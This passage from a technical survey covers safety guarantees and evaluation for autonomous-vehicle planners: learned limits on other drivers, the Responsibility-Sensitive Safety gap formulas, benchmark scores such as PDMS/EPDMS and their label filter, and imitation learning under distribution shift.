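Δ*x* and Δ*y* are the distances in metres along and across the road. The learned rule is that *B* may shrink no faster than *p* × *B*, so drivers must approach more slowly the closer they are. As a rough illustration, if *B* were the gap in metres and *p* were 0.5 per second, a driver 40 metres away could close in at up to 20 metres per second, and one 10 metres away at up to 5. Drivers control their speed only through acceleration, so a second rule of the same form limits how abruptly they may approach the first limit. In the motorway experiment, each rule has only one learned parameter.

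Training adjusts these numbers until the rules fit tightly around what drivers did. It penalises a rule when a recorded driver breaks it, and much less when the rule is looser than necessary. Because these are penalties and not hard constraints, one tailgater shifts the limits only a little.

The recordings come from highway traffic where cars cross each other's paths as they change lanes. Drivers can't see each other's pedals or steering wheels, so the researchers trained a network to predict the other driver's likely actions. When learning from which states a collision could still be avoided, they assumed the other driver would take the worst action within three standard deviations of the prediction.

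They then solved the game again with the learned rules. The other driver still picks the most harmful action, but only from those that leave the automated car a response that keeps the pair within the limits. The automated car then has to choose such a response.

Leung and colleagues compared the result with those from other assumptions over two seconds and at speeds of 15 to 30 metres per second. The table gives shares of all states on the grid.

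| Assumption | Unsafe | Safe, but unsafe in the worst-case game | Unsafe, but safe in the worst-case game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 10.92% | – | – |
| Learned limits | 9.77% | 1.30% | 0.15% |
| Both brake fully | 11.92% | 1.52% | 2.52% |
| Both keep their speed and steering | 12.22% | 1.49% | 2.79% |

The learned limits reclassify about an eighth of the worst-case unsafe states as safe. The unsafe region becomes narrower, so neighbouring vehicles that stay in their lane are treated as less of a threat. The two simpler assumptions classify more states as unsafe overall, yet leave out more of the worst-case unsafe states. These shares count every grid cell equally, including combinations of position and speed that rarely occur in traffic, so they don't measure how much more freely a planner could drive.

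A likely explanation for the 0.15% is that the learned limits also restrict the automated car's own evasive actions, since restricting only the opponent should never make a state less safe.

The researchers also applied the four assumptions to NGSIM, a set of Californian motorway recordings. Higher values are safer, and negative values are unsafe. Because the recordings contain no real collisions, the researchers expected every moment to count as safe. However, the lowest value was −0.37 with the learned limits and −0.38 in the worst case, so at least one moment counted as unsafe under both. It may have been a close call that ended well because the other driver was not hostile, or one of the dataset's many tracking errors. The learned limits were hardly more permissive than the worst case in the least safe moments, but the difference was larger in ordinary traffic, where the median was 4.17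 with the learned limits and 4.04 in the worst case.

Leung and colleagues have not tested a planner that uses these values. They note that the assurance no longer holds when a driver goes outside the learned limits, and suggest adding a detector for unfamiliar behaviour.

Engineers can also vary how much behaviour the limits cover. In *Predicting Stochastic Human Forward Reachable Sets Based on Learned Human Behavior*, Shih (2019) used data from eight volunteers steering a simulated vehicle away from another one. The method draws nested areas around the predicted path, the smallest of which captured 75% of the volunteers' trajectories and the largest 100%. A planner that avoids only the smallest area has more room, but about a quarter of human trajectories may leave it.

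For cyclists, even the data for such limits are scarce. *Interacting safely with cyclists using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that crash records involving cyclists are plentiful but give little insight into the situation before the crash. The paper models how a cyclist responds to the car instead of treating the cyclist as an opponent.

### Updating the limits while driving

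A car can also learn each driver's limits as it encounters that driver. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, start by assuming that a nearby driver accelerates or brakes at no more than 0.2 m/s², a limit they know is too low. Whenever the driver exceeds the current limit, the planner raises it and recalculates the area the driver could reach.

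The planner prepares two trajectories that start out identical. It designs one for speed and comfort, using an ordinary prediction of the traffic. The other is a fallback that must avoid everywhere nearby drivers could reach. The car can drive efficiently as long as the fallback remains available.

In tests on NGSIM motorway scenes, the planners produced these results:

| What the planner assumes about others | Collisions | Average speed | Smallest distance |
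|---|---|---|---|
| A single predicted movement | 27.27% | 19.86 m/s | 0.31 m |
| Acceleration or braking up to 3 m/s² | 0% | 15.75 m/s | 6.53 m |
| Limits learned while driving | 0% | 19.31 m/s | 1.48 m |

The learned limits recovered nearly all the speed lost to the more cautious assumption. However, 27.27% is 3 in 11, and another planner's 18.18% is 2 in 11, so there may have been as few as 11 runs. With no collisions in 11 runs, the true collision rate could be above 20%.

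Yang and colleagues also prove that a safe trajectory always remains available as long as drivers stay within the learned limits. But if a driver has cruised steadily for ten minutes, the planner has observed only gentle behaviour. If a child then runs into the road and the driver brakes hard, the planner learns only then that this driver can brake that hard.

### Learning the value from recorded transitions

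Engineers can avoid the grid by training a neural network to estimate the value from examples, each with a state, an action and the state that followed. This is offline learning, because the network learns from stored data without the car trying out actions. But the recursion requires the best possible action in each state, which may not be among the actions recorded in the data.

In the opening example, if the data contain only ordinary braking of up to 4 m/s², the car seems to need 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. With only 30 metres available, the learned value is positive, so the crash looks unavoidable even though braking at 8 m/s² would prevent it. This could easily happen with highD, where braking harder than 4 m/s² is very rare. A planner that relies on this value has no basis for preferring the emergency stop that would prevent the crash.

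A network may guess at the results of unrecorded actions, but its guesses can be badly wrong, and taking the minimum picks out the most optimistic ones. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024) therefore estimates the minimum from recorded actions only. Cui and colleagues use the same approach in SaFeR, a system that generates difficult test scenes. It trains two networks together. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* first and driving as well as possible afterwards, and its training target is

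(1 − γ)*h*(*s*) + γ max{ *h*(*s*), *V*(*s*′) }

With γ = 0.99, this is almost the recursion above, but the small change makes repeated updates converge to a single solution. *V* is fitted to *Q* by expectile regression, which is least-squares fitting with unequal weights. In SaFeR, an error counts four times as much when *Q* is below *V* as when it is above. This pulls *V* down towards the *Q* values of the better actions without using *Q* for any action missing from the data.

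A weight ratio of four to one does not pull it all the way down. SaFeR sets *h* to −1 when the vehicles are more than 0.3 metres apart and to 16 otherwise. Take a state in which one action avoids the crash (*Q* = −1) and the other doesn't (*Q* ≈ 16). If a share *q* of the examples contains the action that works, the fitted value is

*V* = [16 × 0.2(1 − *q*) − 0.8*q*] / [0.2(1 − *q*) + 0.8*q*]

This is zero or less only if *q* is at least 80%. If half the examples show a successful escape, *V* is 2.4 and the state counts as infeasible. With a ratio of 99 to 1, a share of 14% would be enough, but then a few wrong estimates could make a state with no escape look feasible. A real network also learns from similar states, so these thresholds are only a guide, but they show that the fitted value can fail to reflect rare good reactions.

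Cui and colleagues reduced the problem by training on 300,000 simulated interactions instead of raw recordings. Two planners controlled the test car, and a third of the interactions included a vehicle programmed to cause conflicts. The simulations used human data indirectly, through traffic models trained on recordings.

SaFeR uses the value to keep collisions avoidable in its test scenes. At each step, it takes the 20 movements that a human driver would most likely make in one vehicle, according to the traffic model. It discards those that would leave the test car no way to avoid a collision and, from the rest, picks the one that brings the vehicle closest to the test car. On Waymo scenes, a planner that could react avoided a crash in 86.5% of cases, compared with 52.7% without the feasibility limit.

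These percentages depend on the planner as well as the scenes. A crash may mean that the scene was unsolvable or that the planner drove badly, so at least 86.5% of the scenes were solvable. The same planner also drove the test car in part of the training data, so the learned value may reflect the situations that planner can escape.

### When the data contain no collisions

Recordings without collisions cause the opposite error. If *h* is −1 in every recorded state, the recursion has no positive value to propagate, so *V* is −1 everywhere. A car driving at 20 metres per second towards the obstacle from 20 metres away then looks as safe as one on an empty road.

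Xue and colleagues generate the missing failures with a model, in four steps:

1. They train several networks to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. A large language model turns a written description of the safety rule into code that labels states as unsafe. The code has to be stricter than the rule, so that it also labels states just short of a violation. The researchers check it against up to 100 real violations and against the safe data.
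3. Starting from recorded states, the prediction networks simulate a few steps ahead, with some random variation in the actions. The method keeps the simulations that end in an unsafe state.
4. The value network learns from the recorded and simulated examples by expectile regression. Where the prediction networks disagree, it uses the worst outcome.

They tested this on 17 simulated robot tasks, after removing every violation from the data. The feasibility-guided method from 2024 met the safety threshold, which allows some violations, in none of the tasks by itself and in 15 with the added simulations. But the average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14, which means that much of the safety came from the robots doing less.

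None of the tasks involved road traffic. For driving, engineers can calculate from the vehicles' positions whether they overlap, so they hardly need a language model to define a collision. They do need the simulated steps, which are only as accurate as the prediction networks. In the navigation tasks, where the movements were harder to predict, simulating further ahead made the results less safe. Networks trained only on gentle braking may also be bad at predicting hard braking, the action that matters most in an emergency.

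Another approach counts a state as safe only if the data can prove it. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) needs no model of the vehicle. It uses recorded trajectories and a known limit on how sharply the vehicle's motion can change between similar states and actions to build a set of states guaranteed to lie inside the true safe set. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) does not need this limit to be known, and its guarantee holds with a chosen probability if its statistical assumptions about the motion are right. Both methods err on the side of calling an avoidable crash unavoidable, so test-track recordings of full braking would help them more than additional hours of ordinary traffic.

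### The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Engineers can also use a formula instead of the grid or the network if they assume little enough variety in behaviour. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua did this for Mobileye in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS has five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

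For the first rule, they imagine that the car in front brakes hard. The follower takes a response time ρ to react and might even be accelerating during it. Then it brakes too. The smallest safe gap is

*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*ᵣ) − *v*𝒻²/(2*b*𝒻)

or zero if this is negative. The speeds of the rear and front cars are *v*ᵣ and *v*𝒻. The follower accelerates at no more than *a* while responding and then brakes at *b*ᵣ or harder, while the leader never brakes harder than *b*𝒻. The first three terms are the distance the follower needs to stop, and the last is the distance the leader covers while stopping.

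Take two cars at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and a response time of one second. If the follower may accelerate at 2 m/s² and then brakes at 4, while the leader brakes at 8, the gap has to be

30 + 1 + 128 − 56.25 ≈ 103 metres.

If the follower does not accelerate and both brake equally hard, the last two terms cancel and 30 metres are enough. A common headway of 1.2 seconds is a gap of 36 metres at this speed, which is safe under these assumptions but about a third of the distance required under the other set.

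When the gap becomes too short, RSS requires the follower to make a "proper response", which means accelerating by no more than *a* during the response time, then braking at *b*ᵣ or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a follower who always does this never hits the car in front, as long as that car doesn't brake harder than *b*𝒻 or reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a computer-checked proof to confirm the result for motion along the lane.

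When the gap is too short under RSS, the follower therefore has to respond, but a crash may still be avoidable. At 36 metres, a follower who reacts within a second and brakes as hard as the leader still stops in time.

RSS has a similar formula for cars driving towards each other, which requires enough distance for both to stop. In the earlier example of the parked van, the passing car drives at 6 m/s and the oncoming car is 120 metres away, approaching at 13 m/s. Suppose both have a response time of one second and may accelerate at 2 m/s² during it, after which the oncoming car brakes at 3 m/s² and the passing car at 4 m/s². The required distance is then about 67 metres. The gap shrinks to this distance after 2.8 seconds, but the passing car needs another 2.2 seconds to get back into its lane. Under these assumptions, RSS would require both cars to brake, although without braking they would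 still be 25 metres apart when the passing car was back in its lane.

### What a guarantee is worth when its assumptions come from typical driving

The proof holds for any parameter values, so the protection it offers depends on who chooses them and how. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which documents the company's RSS software, calls its own values "only suggestions and open for discussion". Several projects take the values from human driving. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*, by Huang, Elli and colleagues, calibrates the model on naturalistic recordings, and IAM's *Naturalistic Driving Behavior* describes a project in Arizona to find representative values in US datasets. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts traffic, infers braking and acceleration limits from road users' past movements to make the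 model less cautious.

Suppose an engineer assumes the leader never brakes harder than 4 m/s², which covers 99.99% of the vehicles in highD. With the follower's values unchanged, the required gap falls from 103 metres to 46.5. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s², a follower who does only what the proof requires hits the leader at about 21 metres per second (76 km/h). A follower who brakes as hard as the leader would still stop in time, but the proof does not cover this case.

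The missing 0.01% is also more common than it sounds. In highD's roughly 420 hours of driving, 15 vehicles braked harder than 4 m/s², or about one every 28 hours. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each follow other vehicles for an hour a day would encounter such braking roughly 360 times a day. Few of these events would end in a crash, but they would include most of the emergencies that the guarantee is for.

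The usual reply is that worst-case assumptions would stop traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot make a crash impossible, so the only way to be absolutely safe is to stay parked. If the leader could stop instantly, the formula would require a gap of 159 metres at 30 metres per second. With cars 5 metres long, a lane would carry about 660 vehicles an hour, compared with about 2,600 at a gap of 36 metres. Other drivers would also keep moving into the gap. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that people make the same compromise, since nobody expects the car ahead to brake as hard as a racing car.

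This argument is better at ruling out impossible assumptions than at justifying typical values. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) agrees that using a single worst-case distance for all conditions, from dry roads to icy hills, would produce a car that few people would want to use. It proposes dividing driving conditions into small regions and proving safety within the physical limits of each.

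Human data also supports some of the assumptions better than others. Nearly all drivers follow the rule against suddenly swerving into an occupied lane, and no one could drive alongside anyone else without it, so recordings are a sensible source for this kind of limit. A driver ahead who makes an emergency stop is breaking no rule and may be saving a life, so the limit on that braking should come from what brakes and tyres can do. The limit on the automated car's own braking should also come from its physical capability, which engineers can measure on a test track.

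Physical limits need not make the gap much longer. In the 103-metre example, most of the distance comes from assuming that the follower brakes at only 4 m/s². If it can reliably brake at 8 m/s², the formula requires 39 metres, a headway of 1.3 seconds, even if the leader also brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower accelerates for the first second. If worn tyres reduce the follower's braking to 6 m/s², the required gap grows to 60 metres, so the car needs information about the condition of its tyres and the road.

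## Scoring a plan against the human driver

A planner that keeps a longer gap than most drivers may be safer than they are, but a test against recorded driving can count the extra room as an error, depending on how the plan is scored. Testers mostly measure how far the plan is from the human reference (the recorded driver's trajectory in the same scene), check it against a list of rules, or ask people to rate it.

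### Distance to the recorded trajectory

The usual distance score is the average displacement error, or ADE:

ADE = (1/*T*) Σ over *t* of ‖*p*ₜ − *h*ₜ‖

Here *p*ₜ is the planned position at moment *t*, *h*ₜ is the human's position, and *T* is the number of moments compared. The score needs no map or information about other road users, so testers can compute it for any recording.

Suppose the recorded driver goes round a parked van at a steady 6 metres per second. One planner brakes at 3 m/s² and waits behind the van. If testers compare positions every half-second for four seconds, this plan has an average displacement error (ADE) of 8.2 metres. Another planner copies the human's speed and path but passes 30 centimetres closer and scrapes the van. Its ADE is 0.3 metres, a much better score than that of the plan that stops.

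A planner can also score well without any information about its surroundings. According to *NAVSIM* (2024), about 75% of the scenes in nuScenes involve simple straight driving, and a network that received only the car's own motion matched the best distance scores of its time. Many planners tested on nuScenes also receive a direction command derived from the end of the human's trajectory, which reveals part of the path they are scored against.

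In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) compared the scores of 83 planners and found almost no correlation between average displacement error (ADE) and performance in closed-loop simulation. The mismatch also affects training. Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CLOVER* that a planner that learns to imitate one recorded trajectory may stay close to it and still break the rules, while a plan further away may break none.

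### PDMS and the human's own score

The NAVSIM benchmark tests plans against rules instead. It uses scenes from nuPlan, and the planner has to produce a four-second trajectory for each one. A simulator then drives the car along that trajectory in log replay. The planner can't correct its plan on the way, so this is still an open-loop test. The result is the Predictive Driver Model Score:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

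Cao and colleagues later extended it to the EPDMS:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

| Term | What it checks | Values |
|---|---|---|
| NC | No collision that is the car's fault | 0, ½ or 1 |
| DAC | Stays on the drivable area | 0 or 1 |
| DDC | Drives in the direction of the lane | 0, ½ or 1 |
| TLC | Obeys red lights | 0 or 1 |
| EP | Progress along the route | 0 to 1 |
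| TTC | Keeps a minimum time to collision | 0 or 1 |
| C | Comfortable acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) | 0 or 1 |
| LK | Keeps near the centre of the lane | 0 or 1 |
| HC | Comfort, including the change from the car's recent motion | 0 or 1 |
| EC | Consistency between successive plans | 0 or 1 |

The terms in front of the bracket multiply the rest, so a plan that hits another road user or leaves the road scores zero however well it does otherwise. Inside the bracket, a high value on one term can make up for a low value on another. Papers usually multiply both scores by 100.

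Recorded human driving gets a PDMS of 94.8. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports component scores of 100 for NC, DAC and TTC, 99.9 for comfort and 87.5 for progress. The weighted average is (5 × 87.5 + 5 × 100 + 2 × 99.9)/12 = 94.8, so nearly all of the missing 5.2 points are for progress. The benchmark measures progress relative to PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, and the human drivers made less progress than it did. However, PDM-Closed gets only 94.6 for avoiding at-fault collisions, so some of its extra progress may have ended in collisions with other vehicles.

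The human has perfect safety scores because of how the developers chose the scenes. They removed scenes in which the human scored below 0.8, to ensure that a good solution exists and to remove labelling errors. A trajectory that fails only TTC scores at most 7/12, or 0.58. The screening should therefore remove any scene in which the human caused a collision, left the road or came too close to someone.

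It should also remove scenes in which the human was patient. If the driver waits safely while PDM-Closed finds a way to drive on, the driver's progress may be close to zero, and the score is again about 0.58. The developers also removed easy scenes, in which holding speed and direction scored above 0.8. Together, these steps raised the average human score from 91 to 95.

A score of 94.8 therefore doesn't measure how safely people drive, and a planner that reaches it may be less safe than the human reference. With extra simulated training data, the planner in *Driving on Registers* scores 94.6. Its progress score of 91.6 is higher than the human's, but it gets 99.1 for NC, 99.2 for DAC and 96.9 for TTC. An NC of 99.1 means it caused a collision in between 0.9% and 1.8% of scenes, compared with none for the human. A planner can even outscore the human reference if it gains more from progress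 than it loses from collisions.

### A second stage to test recovery

Cao and colleagues also added a second stage to the test. They generate artificial camera views in advance from positions around the point the human driver reached after four seconds. These positions are up to 2 metres to either side and at 5-metre intervals along the road. The planner plans again from each view. The views nearest to the end of its first plan count most, and the final score is the product of the scores from the two stages. Other vehicles now react to the car by simple rules.

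The two-stage score had a correlation of 0.89 with closed-loop simulation, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. The closed-loop simulator scores its runs by similar rules, so this agreement between two simulated scores isn't evidence about crashes. The comparison also leaves out traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort (EC), because the simulator doesn't score them.

Published EPDMS figures can come from either the single-stage or the two-stage version. The planner in *Code WAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores 92.1 on the ordinary test scenes with the single-stage version and 50.6 on a harder set with the two-stage version.

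### Cancelling a penalty when the human broke the same rule

Strict rules would penalise a planner for crossing into the oncoming lane to pass the van. Cao and colleagues therefore added a filter that gives a plan full marks on any term where the human driver scored zero, whatever the plan does. The filter is meant to prevent penalties for sensible manoeuvres like this one and penalties caused by labelling errors, which are a concern in nuPlan because its traffic light colours are guessed.

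A plan that fails only lane keeping scores 14/16, or 0.875, but it scores 1 if the human failed lane keeping too. The filter has a much larger effect on the terms that multiply the rest of the score. A plan that runs a red light but is otherwise perfect scores 0, or 1 if the recorded driver also ran the light. The filter applies regardless of why the human broke the rule, even if the plan broke it in a different way or much more seriously.

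Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) note in *WA-JEPA* that the filter covers every term except extended comfort, and that it doesn't apply to the artificial views in the second stage. They also list scores from before and after a correction to the benchmark's code, which had not properly carried the filtered terms through to the total. The correction raised the planner SparseDriveV2's score from 86.7 to 90.1. This 3.4-point increase is about twice the gap between the best and fifth-best corrected scores in their comparison, so comparing an old score with a new one is meaningless.

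Cao and colleagues warned that the filter could hide important failures, and called for more research on the trade-off.

### When the filter writes the training labels

*When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the filter also changes what some planners learn. One of these is GTRS-Dense, which chooses among 16,384 candidate trajectories. It learns to predict how each candidate would do on each rule, from labels produced by a version of the benchmark's scoring code. When the human reference fails a rule, that code marks every candidate as passing, so the planner can't learn from that scene which candidates break the rule.

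The researchers regenerated the labels with the filter switched off and compared them with the published ones. The filter had activated in 12,576 of the 103,288 training scenes (12.2%). In 11,237 scenes (10.9%), some candidates had passed a rule and others had failed it, but the filter marked them all as passing, which removed a distinction used in training.

Most of the overwritten labels were for lane keeping, which a plan fails if it stays more than half a metre from the centre of its route for two seconds outside junctions. The filter overwrote lane-keeping labels in 9,982 scenes and red-light labels in 2,156. In a typical lane-keeping case, 14,391 of the 16,384 candidates had failed before the filter passed them all.

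Many of these candidates had strayed much further than the human. Where the filter erased a lane-keeping distinction, the median largest distance from the centre of the route was 1.43 metres for the human and 6.09 metres for the candidates that the filter changed from fail to pass. But 82% of those candidates also failed at least one other rule, so most of them probably kept a bad label.

To find out whether the released planner could still recognise bad lane keeping, Guo and colleagues used a ranking score called AUC, here the chance that the planner rates a passing candidate above a failing one on lane keeping (guessing gives 0.5). They used test scenes that the planner had not trained on:

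| Planner | Scenes where the human failed lane keeping | Matched scenes where the human passed |
|---|---|---|
| GTRS-Dense | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Hydra-MDP, released with the same label file | 0.66 | 0.98 |

The matched scenes had similar numbers of failing candidates, but the scenes where the human failed might still have been harder in general. To check this, the researchers looked at how well each planner predicted which candidates would leave the drivable area, because the filter had never changed the labels for that test. After adjusting for any difference in those predictions, GTRS-Dense still had a gap of 0.24, so general difficulty explains little of the gap.

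They then trained the released GTRS-Dense planner for another 300 steps, using either the published labels or the restored ones, and did this three times with different random seeds. The restored labels raised the AUC on the affected test scenes from about 0.71 to between 0.82 and 0.84. With the filter off during scoring as well, the other results were:

| Change with restored labels, in points | Scenes where the human failed a rule | Other scenes |
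|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | +2.5 to +3.5 | +0.3 to +0.7 |
| Consistency between successive plans (EC) | −6.3 to −7.6 | −0.8 to −2.1 |

The overall EPDMS showed no reliable difference between the two sets of labels. Lane keeping and consistency have the same weight in the formula, so a gain in one and a loss in the other partly cancel out, and the total can hide the effect of the labels.

It is less clear which labels produce the better driver. When the human left the lane for a good reason, the restored labels penalise the right manoeuvre. Guo and colleagues also tried leaving the affected labels out of training, which raised lane keeping by only 0.2 to 0.3 points overall. All these runs were short and started from a planner already trained on the filtered labels, so training from scratch might show a larger effect.

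The filter clearly affects the scores that teams publish. It raises the released planner's EPDMS from 86.6 to 90.0 and its lane-keeping score from 85.8 to 96.5.

The audit also found that the benchmark's labels depend on the processor used to compute them. On a newer Intel processor, the same code did not fully reproduce the published labels for any of 4,992 scenes, and about half the entries differed in a typical scene. The cause was a math library that chooses its routines based on the processor. When the researchers forced it to use the older routine, the labels matched in 4,991 scenes.

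Software faults can affect the human's score too. Guo and colleagues cite another audit in which replayed human driving scored only 74.0 on EPDMS, below two test planners that ignored other road users (79.6 and 79.2). That audit was meant to investigate numerical failures in the simulator, so the low score may reflect the software more than the driving.

### Asking people to rate the options

Rule-based metrics can be unreliable in the rare scenes that matter most. Xu and colleagues point out that time to collision is hard to measure for a flock of birds, and that PDMS heavily penalises a car for leaving the road, even to avoid a crash. For Waymo's WOD-E2E benchmark, they therefore developed the Rater Feedback Score, which compares a plan with trajectories that people have rated.

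For each scene, a rater finds the earliest moment the hazard is visible. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible trajectories from that moment, and software narrows them to a varied set, usually fewer than 12. The rater picks three, including at least one good one, and marks each out of 10. A trajectory loses 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. Raters may deduct more if several faults occur together. The best of the three always has at least 6 points, which Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe and feasible trajectory.

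The benchmark then compares the planner's trajectory with these three at 3 and 5 seconds. Each rated trajectory has a rectangle around it, called a trust region. At 11 metres per second or more, the limits are 4 metres forwards or backwards and 1 metre to either side at 3 seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at 5 seconds. They shrink at lower speeds, to half that size below 1.4 metres per second. A plan inside the region gets the rated trajectory's mark *s*. Outside it, the plan gets

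*s* × 0.1^(*r* − 1)

where *r* is the plan's deviation divided by the limit, in whichever direction is worse. The benchmark takes the best result from the three trajectories at each moment, averages the two moments, and raises any score below 4 to 4.

Suppose the best trajectory has a mark of 10, the other two are far away, and the plan runs 1.5 metres to the side of the best one at 12 metres per second. At 3 seconds, *r* is 1.5 and the plan scores 3.2. At 5 seconds it is inside the region and scores 10, so its final score is the average, 6.6. If the plan were 3 metres to the side at both times, the average would be 1.1 and the floor would raise it to 4.

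Each part of this design can give a safe plan and a less safe one the same score. On the deduction scale, a trajectory whose only fault is a near-miss gets 8, the same as one that brakes unnecessarily and makes slow progress. The trust regions are wide compared with safe passing distances. At 6 metres per second the sideways limit is 0.74 metres at 3 seconds, so if a rated trajectory that leaves the van a metre of room has a 10, a plan that leaves 30 centimetres gets 10 too. Because of the floor, a plan that crashes can get 4, the same as a good plan that is unlike all three rated trajectories.

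Xu and colleagues compared the rater score with ADE for 19 planners submitted to the benchmark and found that the two were only mildly related. WayNet had one of the lowest ADEs, at 2.8, but its rater score was well below most of the others. HMVLM had a higher ADE than many planners but one of the best rater scores. The two metrics measure different things, though this comparison can't show which better measures safety.

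The raters' software also shows them what the other road users did next, which a driver can't know in advance, so they can check each trajectory against what happened. A fast, close pass may look harmless because the cyclist happened not to swerve. Ratings of single scenes also can't show a crash rate.

### Which yardstick to use

Distance error is a suitable measure when the aim is to drive like people, as in simulating other traffic or checking that imitation training is working. Testers should report sideways and lengthwise errors separately, because a sideways error of 30 centimetres can cause a collision, while a lengthwise error of 3 metres on an empty road rarely matters.

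PDMS and EPDMS are better for quickly comparing versions of a planner over thousands of scenes. Testers should look at NC, DAC and TTC before the total, since progress can make up for failures on these metrics. With EPDMS, they should also report the score with the filter on and off, and inspect the scenes where the filter changed the result.

The Rater Feedback Score is most useful in unusual scenes where several options are reasonable or the rules don't fit. It is weaker evidence of a planner's quality if the planner was trained on it. Poutine has the highest score (7.99) among the planners that Xu and colleagues describe in detail, but its developers also used the score as the training reward.

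None of these metrics can replace closed-loop testing. Wang and colleagues' planner scores 99.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions under PDMS, but its collision score is 68.6 in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with realistic camera images. Closed-loop driving isn't the only reason for the drop. HUGSIM's scenes come from datasets that the planner had not trained on, and nearly half of them are in the two hardest categories.

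## Training for situations the recordings lack

A planner trained only to imitate human drivers faces distribution shift once it controls the car, because its own errors lead to situations that the recordings lack.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a planner has learned lane keeping from careful drivers, but a small steering error makes the car drift 2 centimetres to the right every second. In an open-loop test, each plan starts from the recorded position, so the error never exceeds 2 centimetres. In closed-loop driving, each second starts where the last one ended, and the result depends on what the planner does when the car is off centre.

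- If the planner has learned to remove a fifth of any offset each second, the next offset is 0.8*x* + 2. The drift levels off at 10 centimetres.
- If the recordings contain no cars that far off centre, the planner has to guess. Suppose its guesses add a fifth instead, so that the next offset is 1.2*x* + 2. The car is 52 centimetres off after ten seconds and 144 after fifteen. A car 1.8 metres wide has 85 centimetres to spare on each side of a 3.5-metre lane, so it leaves the lane in the thirteenth second.

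Both planners get the same open-loop score.

Good drivers provide few examples of recovery because they correct a drift while it is still small. Drivers who overtake only when there is plenty of room never show how to abandon the manoeuvre halfway. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER* (unrelated to the scene generator SaFeR), note that logs of competent driving rarely show what follows from a mistake. Adding more recordings of careful drivers doesn't help much, and hard scenes of any kind are rare in ordinary driving.

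Waymo researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale found in *ChauffeurNet* (2018) that 30 million examples were not enough for plain imitation. They altered recorded trajectories as if the car had drifted and trained the network to recover. They also added penalties for undesirable events, and the resulting model drove a real car. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), also from Waymo, combined imitation with reinforcement learning, using simple rewards and more than 100,000 miles of urban driving. Imitation alone did well in easy scenes, but the combination cut failures in the hardest ones by over 38%.

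### Scoring alternatives to the recorded trajectory

A recording contains one trajectory, so a planner that imitates it can't learn whether a slightly different one would have been just as good or would have ended in a crash. Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, create alternatives by bending the human trajectory:

*x*ₜ = *h*ₜ + *b*(*r*ₜ)*u*, with *b*(*r*) = 6*r*⁵ − 15*r*⁴ + 10*r*³

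Here *h*ₜ is the human's position at time *t*, and *r* rises from 0 at the first position to 1 at the last. Since *b* also rises smoothly from 0 to 1, the alternative trajectory starts where the human's does and ends displaced by *u* from the human's last position. If *u* is 3 metres forwards, the car drives faster and gets 3 metres further in the same time.

The researchers test thousands of alternatives per scene in log replay and score them with PDMS, a rule-based benchmark score on which recorded human driving gets 94.8. The planner learns to generate trajectories like the best alternatives and to predict scores from all of them, including the failures. Using the good alternatives as targets raised the planner's score by 0.64 points with the rest of the training unchanged. The full system, with extra simulated scenes, reached 95.6. This is probably a little high, because it is the best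 of several evaluations on the test scenes themselves and comes from a single training run.

The alternatives mostly train the planner to make more progress. In 55% of the scenes with usable alternatives, at least one outscored the human, but where the human scored below 95, almost all the missing points were for progress. Because replayed traffic can't react, the simulation doesn't show whether the faster trajectory would have forced someone else to brake.

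### Showing the planner what to avoid

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, use only the failures. Their method, NegWAM, searches a fixed set of about 16,000 trajectories for those that stay within 0.3 to 1 metre of the human's on average but score zero, for example because they hit something. If an unsafe trajectory is *a* metres from the human's and *d* metres from the planner's, the penalty is

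max(0, 0.9*a* − *d*)

With *a* = 0.8, the penalty begins when the plan comes within 72 centimetres of the unsafe trajectory. A plan identical to the human's is never penalised. The network also learns to rank the human trajectory above the unsafe ones in the same scene.

Extra training with unsafe examples raised the planner's EPDMS (the extended version of PDMS) from 37.7 to 40.4 on a hard set of test scenes, while the same amount of extra training without them gave 38.2. The score improved mainly because the planner got better at staying on the road. In the first stage of the test, its score for staying on the road rose from 88.7 to 94.4, while its score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell slightly, from 96.8 to 96.6.

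Closed-loop results in HUGSIM fit the same pattern. The driving score rose from 64.0 to 81.7 in the easy scenes and fell in the other three categories. Look (2026) explains in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* that only the easy scenes have no added cars. So the planner seems to have learned more about road edges than about other vehicles from the unsafe examples.

### Learning from human takeovers

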